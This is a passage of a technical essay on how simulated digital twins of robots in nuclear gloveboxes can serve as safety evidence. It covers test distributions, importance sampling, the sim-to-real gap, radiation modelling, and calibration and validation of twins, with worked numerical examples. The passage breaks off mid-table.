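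For a claim about real work, the test distribution has to match the work. In Bishop and Povyakalo's account of reactor testing, engineers identify the events that could trigger a demand, estimate how frequent each one is, and work out how the plant's temperatures and pressures would change as a result. A glovebox team could do something similar with three sources:

- A task analysis lists the jobs and objects, with the share of the work that each will make up.
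- A hazard analysis adds faults and disturbances, such as a jammed joint or the wrong tool, but usually not how often they occur.
- Operating records, such as inventories and maintenance logs, supply some of the missing frequencies.

Records from manual work can show how many cans and cables a box contains, but not how often a robot's wrist will jam. For new kinds of robot, the team may have to guess how often such problems occur. *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing* (2024), which tested a simulated walking robot by pushing it, notes that no standard for legged robots supplied a suitable distribution of pushes.

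A wrong guess can matter a great deal. Suppose that a controller fails in 1 of every 50 tasks that involve loose cable and in 1 of every 10,000 other tasks, and that the developer expects cable in 1% of tasks. The overall failure rate is then

0.01 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0003

or 3 in 10,000. If cable turns out to be ten times commoner than the developer assumed, the rate becomes

0.10 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0021

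which is seven times higher. At 50 tasks a day, the operator would see a failure about every 10 days instead of every 67. The controller and the twin are the same in both calculations.

The clean-run test would not reliably expose the mistake. At the lower failure rate, 3,000 runs have a 41% chance of producing no failures. The developer could then claim with 95% confidence that the controller fails less than once in 1,000 runs. That claim would be true of the assumed distribution, while the robot in the real box failed about twice in 1,000 tasks.

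If developers record results separately for each type of object, they can recalculate the overall failure rate without new runs when the assumed proportions turn out to be wrong. But only about 30 of those 3,000 runs would have involved cable, and 30 runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of almost 10% on cable. Developers therefore have a good reason to run many more cable scenarios than cable's share of the job would require.

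### Searching for failures

The same reasoning applies to any rare and dangerous condition. If a joint jams once in 5,000 tasks, 3,000 runs drawn at random will more likely than not include no jam. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three goals for a deliberate search: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Only the last gives the developer a number to compare with a required failure rate.

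A search for any failure needs a score that measures how close a successful run came to failing. For collisions, this is often the smallest gap between the arm and whatever it must not hit. The tester changes the scenario, keeps the changes that narrow the gap, and repeats until a run fails.

*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for object shapes that make a trained controller fail. The program starts with a 3D model of an object, such as a USB plug, and moves a few points on its surface. It then runs the unchanged controller on each altered shape from many starting positions, keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates, and alters those again. For one plug-insertion controller, the search found a shape that cut simulated success from 96% to 25%, and another that cut it to 45%. The team 3D-printed both and tried each 40 times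 on a real arm, which succeeded in 22.5% and 55% of attempts, compared with 90% for the original plug. Further training largely removed these weaknesses. The results do not give a failure rate for a robot at work, because nobody knows how often it would encounter such a plug.

Adaptive stress testing aims at the most likely failure. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) describes it as a Markov decision process, which is a problem where an agent makes a series of choices and each one affects the situation in which it makes the next. The agent here is an adversary trained to make the robot fail. In the glovebox, the procedure might go as follows:

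1. The tester decides which disturbances the adversary may use, such as camera noise or slip in the gripper, and specifies how probable each size of disturbance is.
2. At each moment of a simulated run, the adversary picks a disturbance and the simulator computes what the arm does next.
3. The adversary earns a reward if the run ends in a failure, or a partial reward for a near miss, and pays a penalty for every improbable disturbance it used.
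4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the adversary over many runs, until it causes failures with disturbances that are as ordinary as possible.

Without the penalty, the search might return implausible accidents, such as a camera going dark just as two joints jam. With it, the tester may learn that a slightly late grasp and a little condensation on the window are enough to drop a sample. Engineers can act on that, but the probability of that one sequence of disturbances is not the robot's failure rate, because many other sequences may also end in a drop. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) also warns that such searches tend to converge on a single failure and leave the others unexplored.

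### Importance sampling

A tester can favour dangerous scenarios and still obtain a failure rate by correcting for the bias afterwards. This is importance sampling. Let P(s) be the probability of scenario s in real work, and q(s) the probability with which the tester selects it. Each run then has the weight

w(s) = P(s) / q(s)

and after N runs, the estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by N. If the tester selects a scenario 50 times too often, each failure in it counts for a fiftieth.

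In the cable example, suppose the tester uses cable in half of 10,000 runs instead of 1%. Each cable run has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and every other run has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If 100 cable runs fail and no others do, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.02 / 10,000, or 2 in 10,000. Random selection would have produced only about two failures in the same number of runs, too few for a precise estimate. If the operator later reports that cable makes up 10% of the work, the tester can reweight the old runs to get a new estimate of 2 in 1,000.

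In this example, a single failure among the runs without cable would have nearly doubled the first estimate, because it would have counted for as much as 99 cable failures. Importance sampling gives precise results when the tester already has a good idea of where the failures are. If the tester is wrong, a few heavily weighted runs can dominate the estimate, or the failures may not appear at all.

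The correction is impossible if the tester gives some dangerous scenario no chance of being selected, and a very small chance is nearly as bad. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) compares methods on a mathematical test problem with three separate regions of failure. One method missed the third region, and its estimates were clearly biased. A common precaution is to draw some of the runs from the original distribution. If a tenth of the runs come from it, no weight can exceed 10. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture to derive a high-confidence bound on the probability of rare failures.

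In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had to cross ground with bumps and hollows, which varied in distance, sideways position, radius and height. Ten settings for each of these gave 10,000 possible bumps or hollows. The team trained a small neural network on earlier runs to predict which bumps and hollows would make the robot fail, then selected those it scored as more dangerous more often. Failures included falls, hard collisions and getting stuck.

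The original controller's failure rate, estimated from about 120,000 weighted runs, was 3.58 in 10,000. The weighted runs contained at least 681 failures, whereas the same number of randomly selected runs would have contained about 43. The team then trained a specialist controller on the dangerous terrain and used the network's scores to switch between the two controllers. After six rounds of training and an adjustment to the switching threshold, the estimated failure rate fell to 1.47 in 10,000.

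That is a large improvement, but the new system also failed in 335 matched runs in which the original controller had succeeded, so a developer who updates a controller cannot assume that earlier successful runs are still evidence of safety. The failure rates are for scenarios spread evenly over artificial terrain, not for any real site. The same network chose the training scenarios, switched between the controllers and selected the test scenarios, so a blind spot in it could cause failures and make them harder to find.

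He and colleagues also tried the method on a real arm that picked up a banana and put it on a plate. In 50 trials, the estimated failure rate fell from 11.15% to 3.72%. But the weights were so unequal that the 50 trials were only about as informative as 12 equally weighted ones (an effective sample size of 12.44). The 95% interval for the improved system runs from 1.31% to 6.63%, and the team calls the physical estimates imprecise.

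Estimates of this kind can also mislead a developer who is comparing two robots. *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing* found that when two robots performed similarly in the pushing tests, repeating the procedure could change which one appeared safer.

### Measuring coverage

Coverage measures show how much of the operating envelope the tests have reached. The simplest kind divides each parameter's range into intervals and counts the combinations of intervals that contain at least one run. Kim spread his initial runs using Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each parameter's range into as many slices as there are runs and places one run in each slice, so no part of any single range goes untested.

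Combinations are much harder to cover. Eight parameters with ten intervals each make 100 million combinations, and 10,000 runs can reach at most 1 in 10,000 of them. Covering every pair of intervals, such as a heavy object with a slippery surface, is more realistic because there are only 2,800 pairs, but these tests may still miss a failure that needs three conditions at once.

A coverage figure is useful mainly when it is low, because it then identifies untested regions. High coverage is weaker evidence, because the figure omits any condition that nobody listed, such as the stiffness of old cable insulation. Coverage also does not give a failure rate or an example of a failure.

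### A failure that the twin lacks

None of these methods can find a failure that the twin cannot produce, such as the sleeve catching on a fitting when the simulated arm has no sleeve. Suppose the sleeve catches once in 200 real tasks. A million simulated runs without a failure would give an upper bound of 3 in a million on the twin's failure rate, but the real robot would still fail in 0.5% of tasks, or once every four days on average at 50 tasks a day.

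Real trials can reveal a rare failure, but a small number of them probably won't. If a failure occurs once in 200 tasks, the chance that it never occurs in 60 real trials is 0.995⁶⁰, or about 74%. The developer would need about 600 real trials to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A bound that allows for errors in the digital twin also has to draw on real data.

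## What makes the twin differ from reality

The gap is the difference between what happens in the twin and what happens in reality under the same conditions. For example, a sleeve might catch on a fitting in the real box but never in the simulated one. Roboticists often call this the sim-to-real gap or the reality gap. It has many causes, some much easier to correct than others.

### The gap in one scenario and in many

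For a single scenario s, take the quantity that decides safety, such as the peak force on the wall. If the twin gives y_T(s) and the real robot gives y_R(s), the gap is

g(s) = y_R(s) − y_T(s)

Suppose the wall can withstand 100 newtons. In one scenario, the twin predicts 80 newtons and the real arm exerts 110. This 30-newton gap produces a false-safe result, meaning the scenario appears safe in the twin but is unsafe in reality. In another scenario, the twin predicts 20 newtons and the real arm exerts 50. The gap is the same, but the wall survives both in the twin and in reality. A gap therefore matters when it is larger than the margin between the twin's value and the limit. Real runs of the same scenario also vary a little, so engineers need several to distinguish a gap from chance.

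Over a distribution of scenarios, developers usually compare averages. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of the field, define the performance gap as the difference between a controller's average performance in simulation and in reality. They distinguish this from the difference between the two environments themselves. If p_T and p_R are the failure rates in the twin and in reality, then

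p_R − p_T = (rate of false-safe results) − (rate of false alarms)

where a false alarm is a scenario that fails only in the twin. This difference can be zero even if the twin is poor. If 20 of 1,000 scenarios fail in the twin and a different 20 fail in reality, the two failure rates agree exactly, but the twin has missed every real failure. The agreement would also probably disappear if the mix of work changed.

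False-safe results may be more common than false alarms when developers train and test a controller in the same twin. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a controller can perform very well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's errors. For example, it may learn to pick up a can by its rim because that grip holds in simulation, although a real can would slip. A test in the same twin has the same error, so the controller passes.

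### Wrong values and missing physics

Some of the gap comes from wrong parameter values in suitable equations. Suppose a gripper squeezes a one-kilogram can between two fingers with a force of 12 newtons. Friction at the two contacts can support a weight of up to

2 × μ × 12 newtons

where μ is the coefficient of friction. The can weighs 9.8 newtons. If μ is 0.5 in the twin, friction can support 12 newtons, and the can stays in the gripper. If the real value is 0.4, friction can support only 9.6 newtons, and the can falls. Calibration, which means adjusting the twin's parameters until its output fits real data, can correct this error. After a few failed lifts on the real robot, engineers lower μ to 0.4 and the simulated can falls too.

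Now suppose that μ really is 0.5, but the rubber pads on the fingers relax under load, so the squeeze weakens from 12 newtons to 9 over a minute. The real can stays up for a while and then falls. If the twin has no equation for relaxing rubber, no value of μ will reproduce this. At 0.5 the simulated can stays up indefinitely, and at 0.4 it falls immediately, even in short lifts that succeed in reality. If the engineers calibrated the twin only on ten-second lifts, it would fit their data well but wrongly show every long carry as safe.

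Some differences would remain even if the twin had the right equations and nearly perfect values. A dropped coil of cable can land differently after a tiny change in how it was held. For events like this, a twin can at best reproduce the range of outcomes and how often each one occurs.

### Fidelity and accuracy for a purpose

A twin has high fidelity if it resembles reality in detail, but it is accurate for a purpose if the gap is small in the quantities that the decision depends on. Isaac Sim, a simulator from NVIDIA, can trace rays of light to produce photorealistic images. A developer could use it to reproduce every scratch on the can and every reflection in the window, but take the friction coefficient, μ = 0.5, from a textbook. In simulation, the controller would find the can, grip it with 12 newtons and carry it safely across the box. If the real value is 0.4, the real robot would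 drop the can every time, and making the images more realistic would not reveal the problem.

A twin can be accurate for one question and useless for another, so a safety case has to specify which quantities the twin is meant to predict. Photorealism, for example, matters more if the twin is used to test whether the controller can recognise a can behind scratched glass.

### Contact, soft materials and motors

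Contact is hard to simulate because materials deform, friction changes with speed, and surfaces alternate between sticking and slipping. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, simulators save computing time by treating contacts as points, simplifying friction, or putting an imaginary spring and damper between the two surfaces. They also replace detailed shapes with simpler ones and check for collisions only at intervals.

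A rough calculation with invented figures shows how such a shortcut can affect a safety verdict. If an arm with effective mass m hits a springy wall of stiffness k at speed v, the peak force is about

F = v√(km)

Suppose a robot arm with a mass of 5 kilograms hits a containment wall at 10 centimetres a second. If the stiffness is a million newtons per metre, the peak force is about 224 newtons. If the developer makes the simulated wall ten times softer so that the simulation runs stably with longer time steps, the peak force in the twin is about 71 newtons. If the wall cracks at 100 newtons, the real arm would breach the containment, but the twin would show no damage.

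Soft materials cause a different problem, because most robot simulators model objects as perfectly rigid. A glove that hangs into the box moves when the arm brushes against it, and the gripper can pinch and pull it. If the twin represents the glove as a fixed solid, the arm bumps into it. If the twin leaves the glove out, the arm passes through empty space. Neither version can show the glove tearing, which would breach containment. A bag of waste also changes shape when the arm lifts it. Its weight shifts, and a sharp object inside may push through the plastic.

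Simulated motors usually deliver the commanded torque at once, while real ones lag and have some play in their gears. Manufacturers also build filters and current limits into the electronics, often without giving users access to them. If the total lag is 50 milliseconds, a gripper moving at 10 centimetres a second is 5 millimetres from its expected position. Wear adds to the error. In an arm with a reach of about 90 centimetres, a tenth of a degree of play at the base moves the gripper by about 1.6 millimetres. These errors are harmless in open space but can produce false-safe results when the arm works close to a wall.

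Real robots also have protections that simulators tend to omit, such as virtual walls that the arm is not allowed to cross and a gradual stop when communication fails, so the twin may show a collision that the real machine would have prevented. But if the controller has never encountered a forced stop, nobody knows what it will do afterwards with a half-gripped sample.

### Cameras, objects and people

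Real camera noise depends on brightness, temperature and motion, and the camera's own software changes it further, but many simulators just add random noise of a fixed size to their images. In *Camera simulation for robot simulation* (2022), the estimated noise in the real images was less than half of the smallest brightness step those images could represent, because image processing and downsizing had removed most of it, so adding noise to the simulated images would have made them less like the real ones. Noise has to be measured on the final image that the controller receives.

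Windows are a bigger worry in a glovebox. A flat acrylic pane 10 millimetres thick, viewed at 45 degrees, shifts the line of sight by about 3 millimetres. Engineers can correct for that with a single calibration, but a wrinkled or warped pane shifts each part of the scene by a different amount, and the pattern changes if the camera moves. Glare can hide an object completely. A controller that works when the simulated window is perfectly clear may therefore reach to the wrong place in reality or hit a can it did not detect.

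A twin can differ from reality because it lacks some of the objects the robot will handle. In plug-insertion tests by Goel and colleagues, a twin that contained only the normal plug would have overestimated the real arm's success rate with one of the altered plugs by more than 70 percentage points. Once the team simulated that plug's shape, the simulated success rate was within 3 points of the real one. The simulated physics was adequate for this task, and the large error came from the missing shape.

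Nuclear waste includes many objects that differ from a standard model. *Simulating Ionising Radiation in Gazebo for Robotic Nuclear Inspection Challenges* (Wright et al., 2021) provides a tool that adds dents, bulges and surface corrosion to identical simulated storage drums so that each one is different.

People are harder to simulate than drums. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulated people usually follow fixed patterns with basic reactions. If the simulated supervisor always presses the stop button within half a second, an arm moving at 10 centimetres a second travels at most 5 centimetres before the press. A real supervisor who has watched the robot work without trouble for six hours might take three seconds, and the arm would travel 30 centimetres. The simulated supervisor would then prevent accidents that would happen in reality. The twin can also overstate failures, because an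 experienced operator may notice a bad grasp early and prevent a failure that occurs in the simulation.

Aljalbout and colleagues describe the symptoms of each kind of mismatch but rarely say how large the mismatch is. Its size depends on the robot and the task, so the developer has to measure it on the actual equipment.

### Simulating a radiation field

Robots that respond to radiation need a simulated radiation field, partly because an ordinary mock-up has no radiation. Wright and colleagues point out that if a robot is supposed to retreat when its accumulated dose gets too high, a trial without radiation never triggers that behaviour.

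Physicists usually calculate radiation fields with Monte Carlo codes, which follow the random paths of millions of individual particles. These codes are accurate but too slow to run alongside a moving robot. Wright and colleagues therefore wrote a much simpler program for Gazebo. It treats each radioactive object as a point that emits gamma rays, draws an imaginary line from there to the detector, and works out how much of each material the line passes through. With one source and one material in the way, the reading is

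I = A × ½(1 − d/√(r² + d²)) × e^(−αz)

Here A is the strength of the source, d is its distance from the detector, r is the detector's radius, z is the thickness of the material, and α measures how strongly that material absorbs gamma rays. Except very close to the source, doubling the distance cuts the reading to about a quarter. In the example given, five centimetres of water let through about 64% of the rays, and five centimetres of concrete about 39%. The program adds the contributions of all the sources and can include the random fluctuations of real radioactive decay.

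The team compared the Gazebo program with MCNP6, an established Monte Carlo code, using a simulated caesium-137 source surrounded by blocks of water and concrete. Readings from both programs followed the same pattern as distance and shielding changed. MCNP6 took about an hour for each data point, and the Gazebo program was around a million times faster.

This comparison offers limited reassurance because MCNP6 is itself a simulation, although a well-tested one. The Gazebo program also ignores scattering, in which gamma rays bounce off walls and benches and lose energy. The team counted only rays close to caesium's original energy in the MCNP6 results, which excluded most of the scattered rays, so the comparison could not show how much the omission matters. Leaving out scattering makes the simulated dose too low, particularly behind shielding, so the simulation understates the danger.

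The program also omits alpha particles, beta particles and neutrons. That is reasonable for a robot inspecting drums, because gamma rays do most of the damage to electronics, but it is a serious omission for the robotic glovebox. Contamination that escapes from a glovebox can be dangerous mainly because it emits alpha particles inside the body, and assessing the risk of criticality requires modelling neutrons. A low gamma reading in such a twin provides no evidence about either hazard.

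Another approach is to run the Monte Carlo code in advance and store the results as maps that the simulated robot can look up. *Physics-Guided Robotic Radiation Source Localization along Arbitrary Measurement Paths in Unstructured Environments* (2026) does this with the code OpenMC, using 18 industrial radiation sources and 108,000 simulated robot paths. This keeps more of the physics, but each map is valid only while everything stays in place. A glovebox robot moves the sources and the shielding as part of its job, so its map would go out of date with every task.

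Trials with real robots do not always test whether the simulated radiation is right. *Zephyron* (2026), a design study for a mobile robot, describes earlier experiments in which one team replaced gamma sources with radio transmitters and another used infrared beacons. Radio waves reflect off walls, which can distort the map, and infrared light cannot pass through a steel drum as gamma rays can. Such trials can test how a robot navigates and builds a map, but even if their results match a simulation, they provide little evidence that it models radiation correctly.

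### What radiation does to the robot

Even with a perfect radiation map, a simulation is incomplete if radiation doesn't affect the simulated robot. Wright and colleagues' program adds up the dose that the robot receives, but the robot's camera and motors keep working as before. Real gamma rays knock electrons loose in a camera's sensor, which produces bright spots in the image, and over time they damage the electronics.

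Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Nuclear Radiation Degradation Study on HD Camera Based on CMOS Image Sensor*, exposed five ordinary industrial cameras to gamma rays for eight hours, at dose rates from 1 to 100 grays an hour (the gray is the unit of absorbed dose). The images became brighter and noisier at higher dose rates, especially in dark areas. At 10 grays an hour, the signal-to-noise ratio fell by no more than 5 decibels, so noise grew by a factor of up to about 1.8 relative to the signal. The losses were much larger at 20 grays an hour and above. At 100 grays an hour, the camera could not survive more than eight hours.

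A developer could add these effects to a twin, but would need data for the specific camera model. *Strong Radiation Field Online Detection and Monitoring System with Camera* compared two models at about 80 grays an hour and found that one was much more sensitive than the other. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their test did not separate the effect of the dose rate from that of the total dose. The difference matters for a twin because some of the noise may stop when the robot moves away from the source, while accumulated damage remains. Tools for simulating the sensor itself exist. *Multimodal learning enables instant ionizing radiation alerts on unmodified mobile phones* (2025) used one developed at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, to study how gamma rays affect a phone camera.

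Robot arms may tolerate radiation better than cameras. Zhang, Hutson and colleagues (2020), in *Radiation Tolerance Testing Methodology of Robotic Manipulator Prior to Nuclear Waste Handling*, repeatedly ran a KUKA arm through the same one-minute movement near a cobalt-60 source that gave its gripper about 10 grays an hour. They recorded the position and torque of each joint 100 times a second and compared the readings with others taken before the exposure. The editorial *Robotics in Extreme Environments* describes the arm as "surprisingly robust to radiation". However, the arm's control box was outside the room, behind concrete walls, so the result does not apply to a robot with an onboard computer.

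These dose rates are far above those in an ordinary glovebox, where technicians now work by hand. At 10 grays an hour, a person would receive a usually fatal dose in about half an hour. A glovebox twin can probably leave out short-term camera damage if engineers have measured the dose rate where the cameras will sit. A hot-cell twin has to include it, because a controller exposed only to clean images may fail to find a dark object among the bright spots.

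### Narrowing the gap

Engineers usually correct wrong parameter values through system identification, which calibrates the equations that describe a robot and its surroundings. They record the real arm as it moves, send the same commands to the twin, and measure how far the two differ. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference, and the process repeats. *Traversing the Reality Gap via Simulator Tuning* (2020) did this for two popular simulators, using motion-capture recordings of a real robot. The tuned simulators matched the robot better than they did with generic settings. Engineers can estimate delays and control frequencies in the same way.

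A twin can fit its calibration data well with the wrong physical values. When an arm slowly pushes a box across a bench, a 1-kilogram box with a friction coefficient of 0.4 resists with the same force as a 2-kilogram box with a coefficient of 0.2, so pushing data cannot distinguish the two. A twin with the wrong pair of values would predict every slow push correctly but be wrong about the weight by a factor of two when the arm lifts the box. The calibration movements therefore have to resemble the ones that matter for safety.

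If a simulator leaves out some physics, engineers can write better equations or train a neural network to correct the simulator's output. Aljalbout and colleagues call the second approach a learned residual model and cite examples that correct for friction, flexible parts and a soft pneumatic arm. The network can correct for physics that nobody has written equations for, but it must be trained on recordings of real behaviour. Few operators will have recordings of a cracking window or a tearing glove, so the correction is least reliable in the accidents that a safety case is about.

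Scene reconstruction, for example by Gaussian splatting, can improve the twin's geometry and appearance but not its values for weight and friction. Some recent systems generate a complete 3D model of an object from a single photograph, so the far side is a guess. Others try to infer from video how doors and drawers move, but Aljalbout and colleagues found in 2025 that a considerable gap remained between these systems' output and reality.

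TwinBridge shows how useful such reconstructions can be for training. Its controller had also trained on the real robot before it achieved a high success rate on real tasks, so that rate doesn't measure the twin's accuracy. Measuring accuracy would require comparing the twin's predictions with real results from before the controller trained on the real robot.

Developers can also change the robot. Halving the arm's speed halves the peak force in the collision formula, the error in that force from a badly chosen stiffness, and the position error from motor lag. Running the same filters, control rates and safety checks in the twin as on the real machine removes another source of error with little effort. These measures make the twin better evidence because they bring its behavior closer to the real robot's.

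### Training a controller to tolerate the gap

In domain randomisation, developers vary friction, weight, lighting, delays and other simulation settings between training runs. A controller that succeeds across all these variations is more likely to work in reality, even if none of them matches it exactly. Aljalbout and colleagues credit the method with some of the most impressive results in robotics, including four-legged walking and drone racing at the level of human champions.

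The can example shows why this may improve the robot without improving the twin. If friction varies from run to run and the controller cannot measure it, the controller may learn to squeeze every can with 30 newtons instead of 12, which is enough to hold the can even if μ is as low as 0.2. The stronger squeeze also happens to compensate for the relaxing pads. If it weakens by a quarter, to 22.5 newtons, friction can still easily support the can at the real μ of 0.5. The robot now completes long carries in reality, as it does in the twin, so the performance gap has disappeared.

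But the twin still has no equation for how rubber relaxes. If the developer later trains a gentler controller because 30 newtons crushes some of the older containers, the twin will again give false-safe results for long carries. Good agreement for one controller is therefore weak evidence that the twin will predict the next one's behavior accurately. The developer also knows about the agreement only because somebody tested the first controller on the real robot.

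A twin used as safety evidence has to be accurate where the robot is close to failing. Researchers who want better controllers have almost the opposite requirement, so they have good reason to tolerate inaccuracy there. Aljalbout and colleagues argue that reducing the performance gap matters more in practice than reducing the reality gap. They cite work in which a model that was accurate mainly where the robot does well produced better control than a model that was equally accurate everywhere.

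Developers can strengthen the evidence by varying the simulation during testing as well as training. Suppose the robot carries a can safely in the twin at every friction coefficient from 0.2 to 0.8. The safety argument then needs evidence only that the real coefficient lies in that range, which is much easier to obtain than an exact value. The developer should report the worst result in the range. These tests cover only friction. If the simulated grip never weakens, they provide no evidence about a gripper whose pads relax and loosen its hold.

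## Checking a twin against real data

Engineers validate a twin by comparing it with real data that they did not use for calibration, to see whether it is accurate enough for its intended use. For example, they could carry a can for a minute with the real gripper, repeat the run in the twin and compare the two. This comparison would reveal that the gripper's pads relax.

### The procedure

Engineering standards use different terms but share most of the following steps. In this example, the developer wants to use a twin to show that the arm will not crack the glovebox wall.

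1. State the intended use and the safety quantity. Here the quantity is the peak force on the wall, which must stay below 100 newtons. The developer also decides in advance how large an error is tolerable.
2. Verify the software. Engineers check that the code implements the equations they chose and that the numerical solution is accurate. For example, they can halve the simulator's time step and see whether the peak force changes.
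3. Calibrate the twin by adjusting stiffness, friction and delays until it fits one set of real recordings.
4. Validate it. Engineers freeze the parameters, predict the results of new real trials, and compare the predictions with what happens.
5. Quantify the uncertainty that comes from imprecise sensors, uncertain parameters and variation between real runs.
6. State the region in which the result holds, such as rigid objects of up to 2 kilograms and speeds of up to 10 centimetres a second.
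7. Repeat the relevant steps when the robot, the glovebox or the twin changes.

*Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* (Parvinian, Pathmanathan and colleagues, 2019) describes verification as checking whether developers solved the equations correctly, and validation as checking whether they solved the correct equations. If a developer makes the simulated wall ten times too soft to keep the simulation stable, the twin can pass verification, because the software solves its equations accurately. It should fail validation when developers compare a simulated collision with a real arm hitting a real wall.

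The uncertainty in step 5 affects the verdict. If the twin's error can reach 15 newtons, a predicted force of 80 newtons is safely below the limit, but a prediction of 90 is not. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, 2024) requires at least some overlap between the uncertainty ranges of the model and the real data before a comparison counts as favourable. Overlap alone is a weak test, because a twin that predicts 80 newtons give or take 60 will overlap with almost any real measurement. The developer therefore also needs a limit on the width of the range.

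Step 6 is easy to get wrong when several conditions vary together. If engineers test heavy loads only at low speed and light loads only at high speed, they cover the full range of each but miss heavy loads at high speed, when the arm hits hardest. NASA requires a warning on any result from outside the validated region, stating which limit the user exceeded, by how much, and how that could affect the result.

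Step 7 is awkward for a twin because engineers are supposed to keep updating it, and repeating every physical trial after each update would be impractical. A reasonable compromise is to rerun a fixed set of recorded scenarios automatically after every update, and to run new physical trials when a parameter has changed by more than an agreed amount. But if engineers keep choosing the updates that do best on the fixed set, they gradually calibrate the twin to that set.

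### Why calibration data cannot be reused

Calibration fits a twin partly to the real system and partly to the random errors in the measurements. Those errors will be different next time. For a model that is linear in its k adjustable parameters and has the right equations, a least-squares fit to n independent measurements gives

expected squared error on the calibration data = σ²(1 − k/n)

expected squared error on new data = σ²(1 + k/n)

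where σ is the standard deviation of the measurement noise and the new measurements repeat the same conditions. Suppose engineers fit five parameters to ten force measurements with noise of 4 newtons. The typical error is about 2.8 newtons on the calibration data and 4.9 newtons on new data. With ten parameters, the twin would fit all ten measurements perfectly, however noisy they were. With 100 measurements and five parameters, the two errors would be almost equal, at 3.9 and 4.1 newtons.

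More data of the same kind would not reveal missing physics, though. If every recording is of a ten-second lift, validating against held-out recordings will not show that the pads relax. The held-out data need to differ from the calibration data in the same ways that real work will. For the glovebox, that means holding out whole days, unfamiliar objects and long carries.

Medical engineers have a similar problem with devices that automatically adjust a patient's drugs, fluids or breathing support, because they test the control software on simulated patients. Parvinian and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classify calibration as part of building a model, not assessing it, but they found that developers regularly present a good calibration fit as evidence that a patient model is credible. Many groups had also modified an old model of how blood pressure responds to a drug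 so that they could test controllers on more varied patients, but these groups rarely provided evidence that the modified model still behaved like a real patient.

### Components, replays and closed-loop trials

Engineers can compare a twin with reality at three levels. A component test examines one part by itself, such as a joint, a camera or the friction of a finger pad. In a replay, engineers record the commands sent to the real arm, send the same commands to the twin, and compare the movements. This is an open-loop test, because the twin's movements cannot change the commands. In a closed-loop trial, the controller uses the twin's simulated sensor readings to compute its next command, as it uses real readings on the real robot.

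A small error can pass the first two tests and cause an accident in the third. Suppose the real arm carries out each command a fifth of a second late, and the twin has no delay. In a component test, engineers command the arm to move to a point, and it stops in the same place as the simulated arm. Engineers who time the movement might notice the delay but consider it unimportant in a slow machine. In a replay at 2 centimetres a second, the simulated arm is 4 millimetres ahead of the real one while both are moving, so the twin also passes this test if the tolerance is 5 millimetres.

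Now let the controller react. Five times a second it measures the gripper's sideways distance x from a can, and commands a correction of 1.2 times that distance. The distance at the next step is

x(t+1) = x(t) − 1.2 x(t) in the twin

x(t+1) = x(t) − 1.2 x(t−1) on the real arm

because the real arm is still carrying out the previous command. Both start 5 millimetres from the can.

| Time | Distance in the twin | Distance on the real arm |
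|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 5 mm | 5 mm |
| 0.6 seconds | 0 mm | −7 mm |
| 1.2 seconds | 0 mm | 10 mm |
| 1.8 seconds | 0 mm | −13 mm |
| 2.4 seconds | 0 mm | 17 mm |
| 3.0 seconds | 0 mm | −21 mm |

The simulated gripper settles almost immediately. The real one swings further with each correction, because the correction is based on a position the gripper has already left, and after three seconds it hits anything within 2 centimetres of the can. Training a controller in this twin would do little to discourage such strong corrections, because they work well in the simulation.

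Errors can also grow through the controller's choices. If two cans are almost equally close, a one-millimetre error in the simulated image may lead the controller to reach for a different can than it did in the real run, and after that the simulated and real runs have little in common.

Feedback can also hide errors. A cautious controller that makes small corrections would reach the can in the twin and in reality, so its closed-loop trials would agree well and the missing delay would go unnoticed. Engineers therefore need all three kinds of test. Closed-loop trials test the safety claim most directly, while component tests and replays help locate the cause when the results disagree.

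### Measures of agreement

The most direct measure for a replay is trajectory error, the distance between the real and simulated positions at each moment. Engineers can report its average or its maximum over a run. The maximum is more informative for collisions, but the direction of the error also matters. If the arm lags 5 millimetres behind along its path, the error may be harmless, but the same error to one side may make the arm touch the wall.

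Closed-loop runs vary, so it is often better to compare the distribution of outcomes over many runs. Let F_T(x) be the fraction of twin runs with a peak force of at most x, and F_R(x) the same fraction for real runs. Two common measures are

Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance = the largest value of |F_R(x) − F_T(x)|

Wasserstein distance = the area between the two curves F_R and F_T

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is a number between 0 and 1. The Wasserstein distance is in newtons and gives the average amount by which the simulated forces would have to shift to match the real ones. Both can be small when the twin is dangerously wrong. Suppose every run in the twin produces 50 newtons, while 99% of real runs produce 50 newtons and 1% produce 150. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 0.01 and the Wasserstein distance is 1 newton, yet the real arm exceeds the wall's 100-newton limit in 1% of runs. For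 safety, engineers should compare the highest forces separately.

Other measures compare several controllers. Pearson correlation, r, is 1 if the real success rates rise in a straight line with the simulated ones, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Mean maximum rank violation measures how badly the twin puts controllers in the wrong order. For each controller, one finds the largest difference in real success rate between it and any controller that the twin ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these differences over all the controllers. A score of 0 means the order is right.

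Suppose that five controllers achieve these success rates:

| Controller | Twin | Reality | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| B | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| C | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| D | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| E | 90% | 70% | 20 points |

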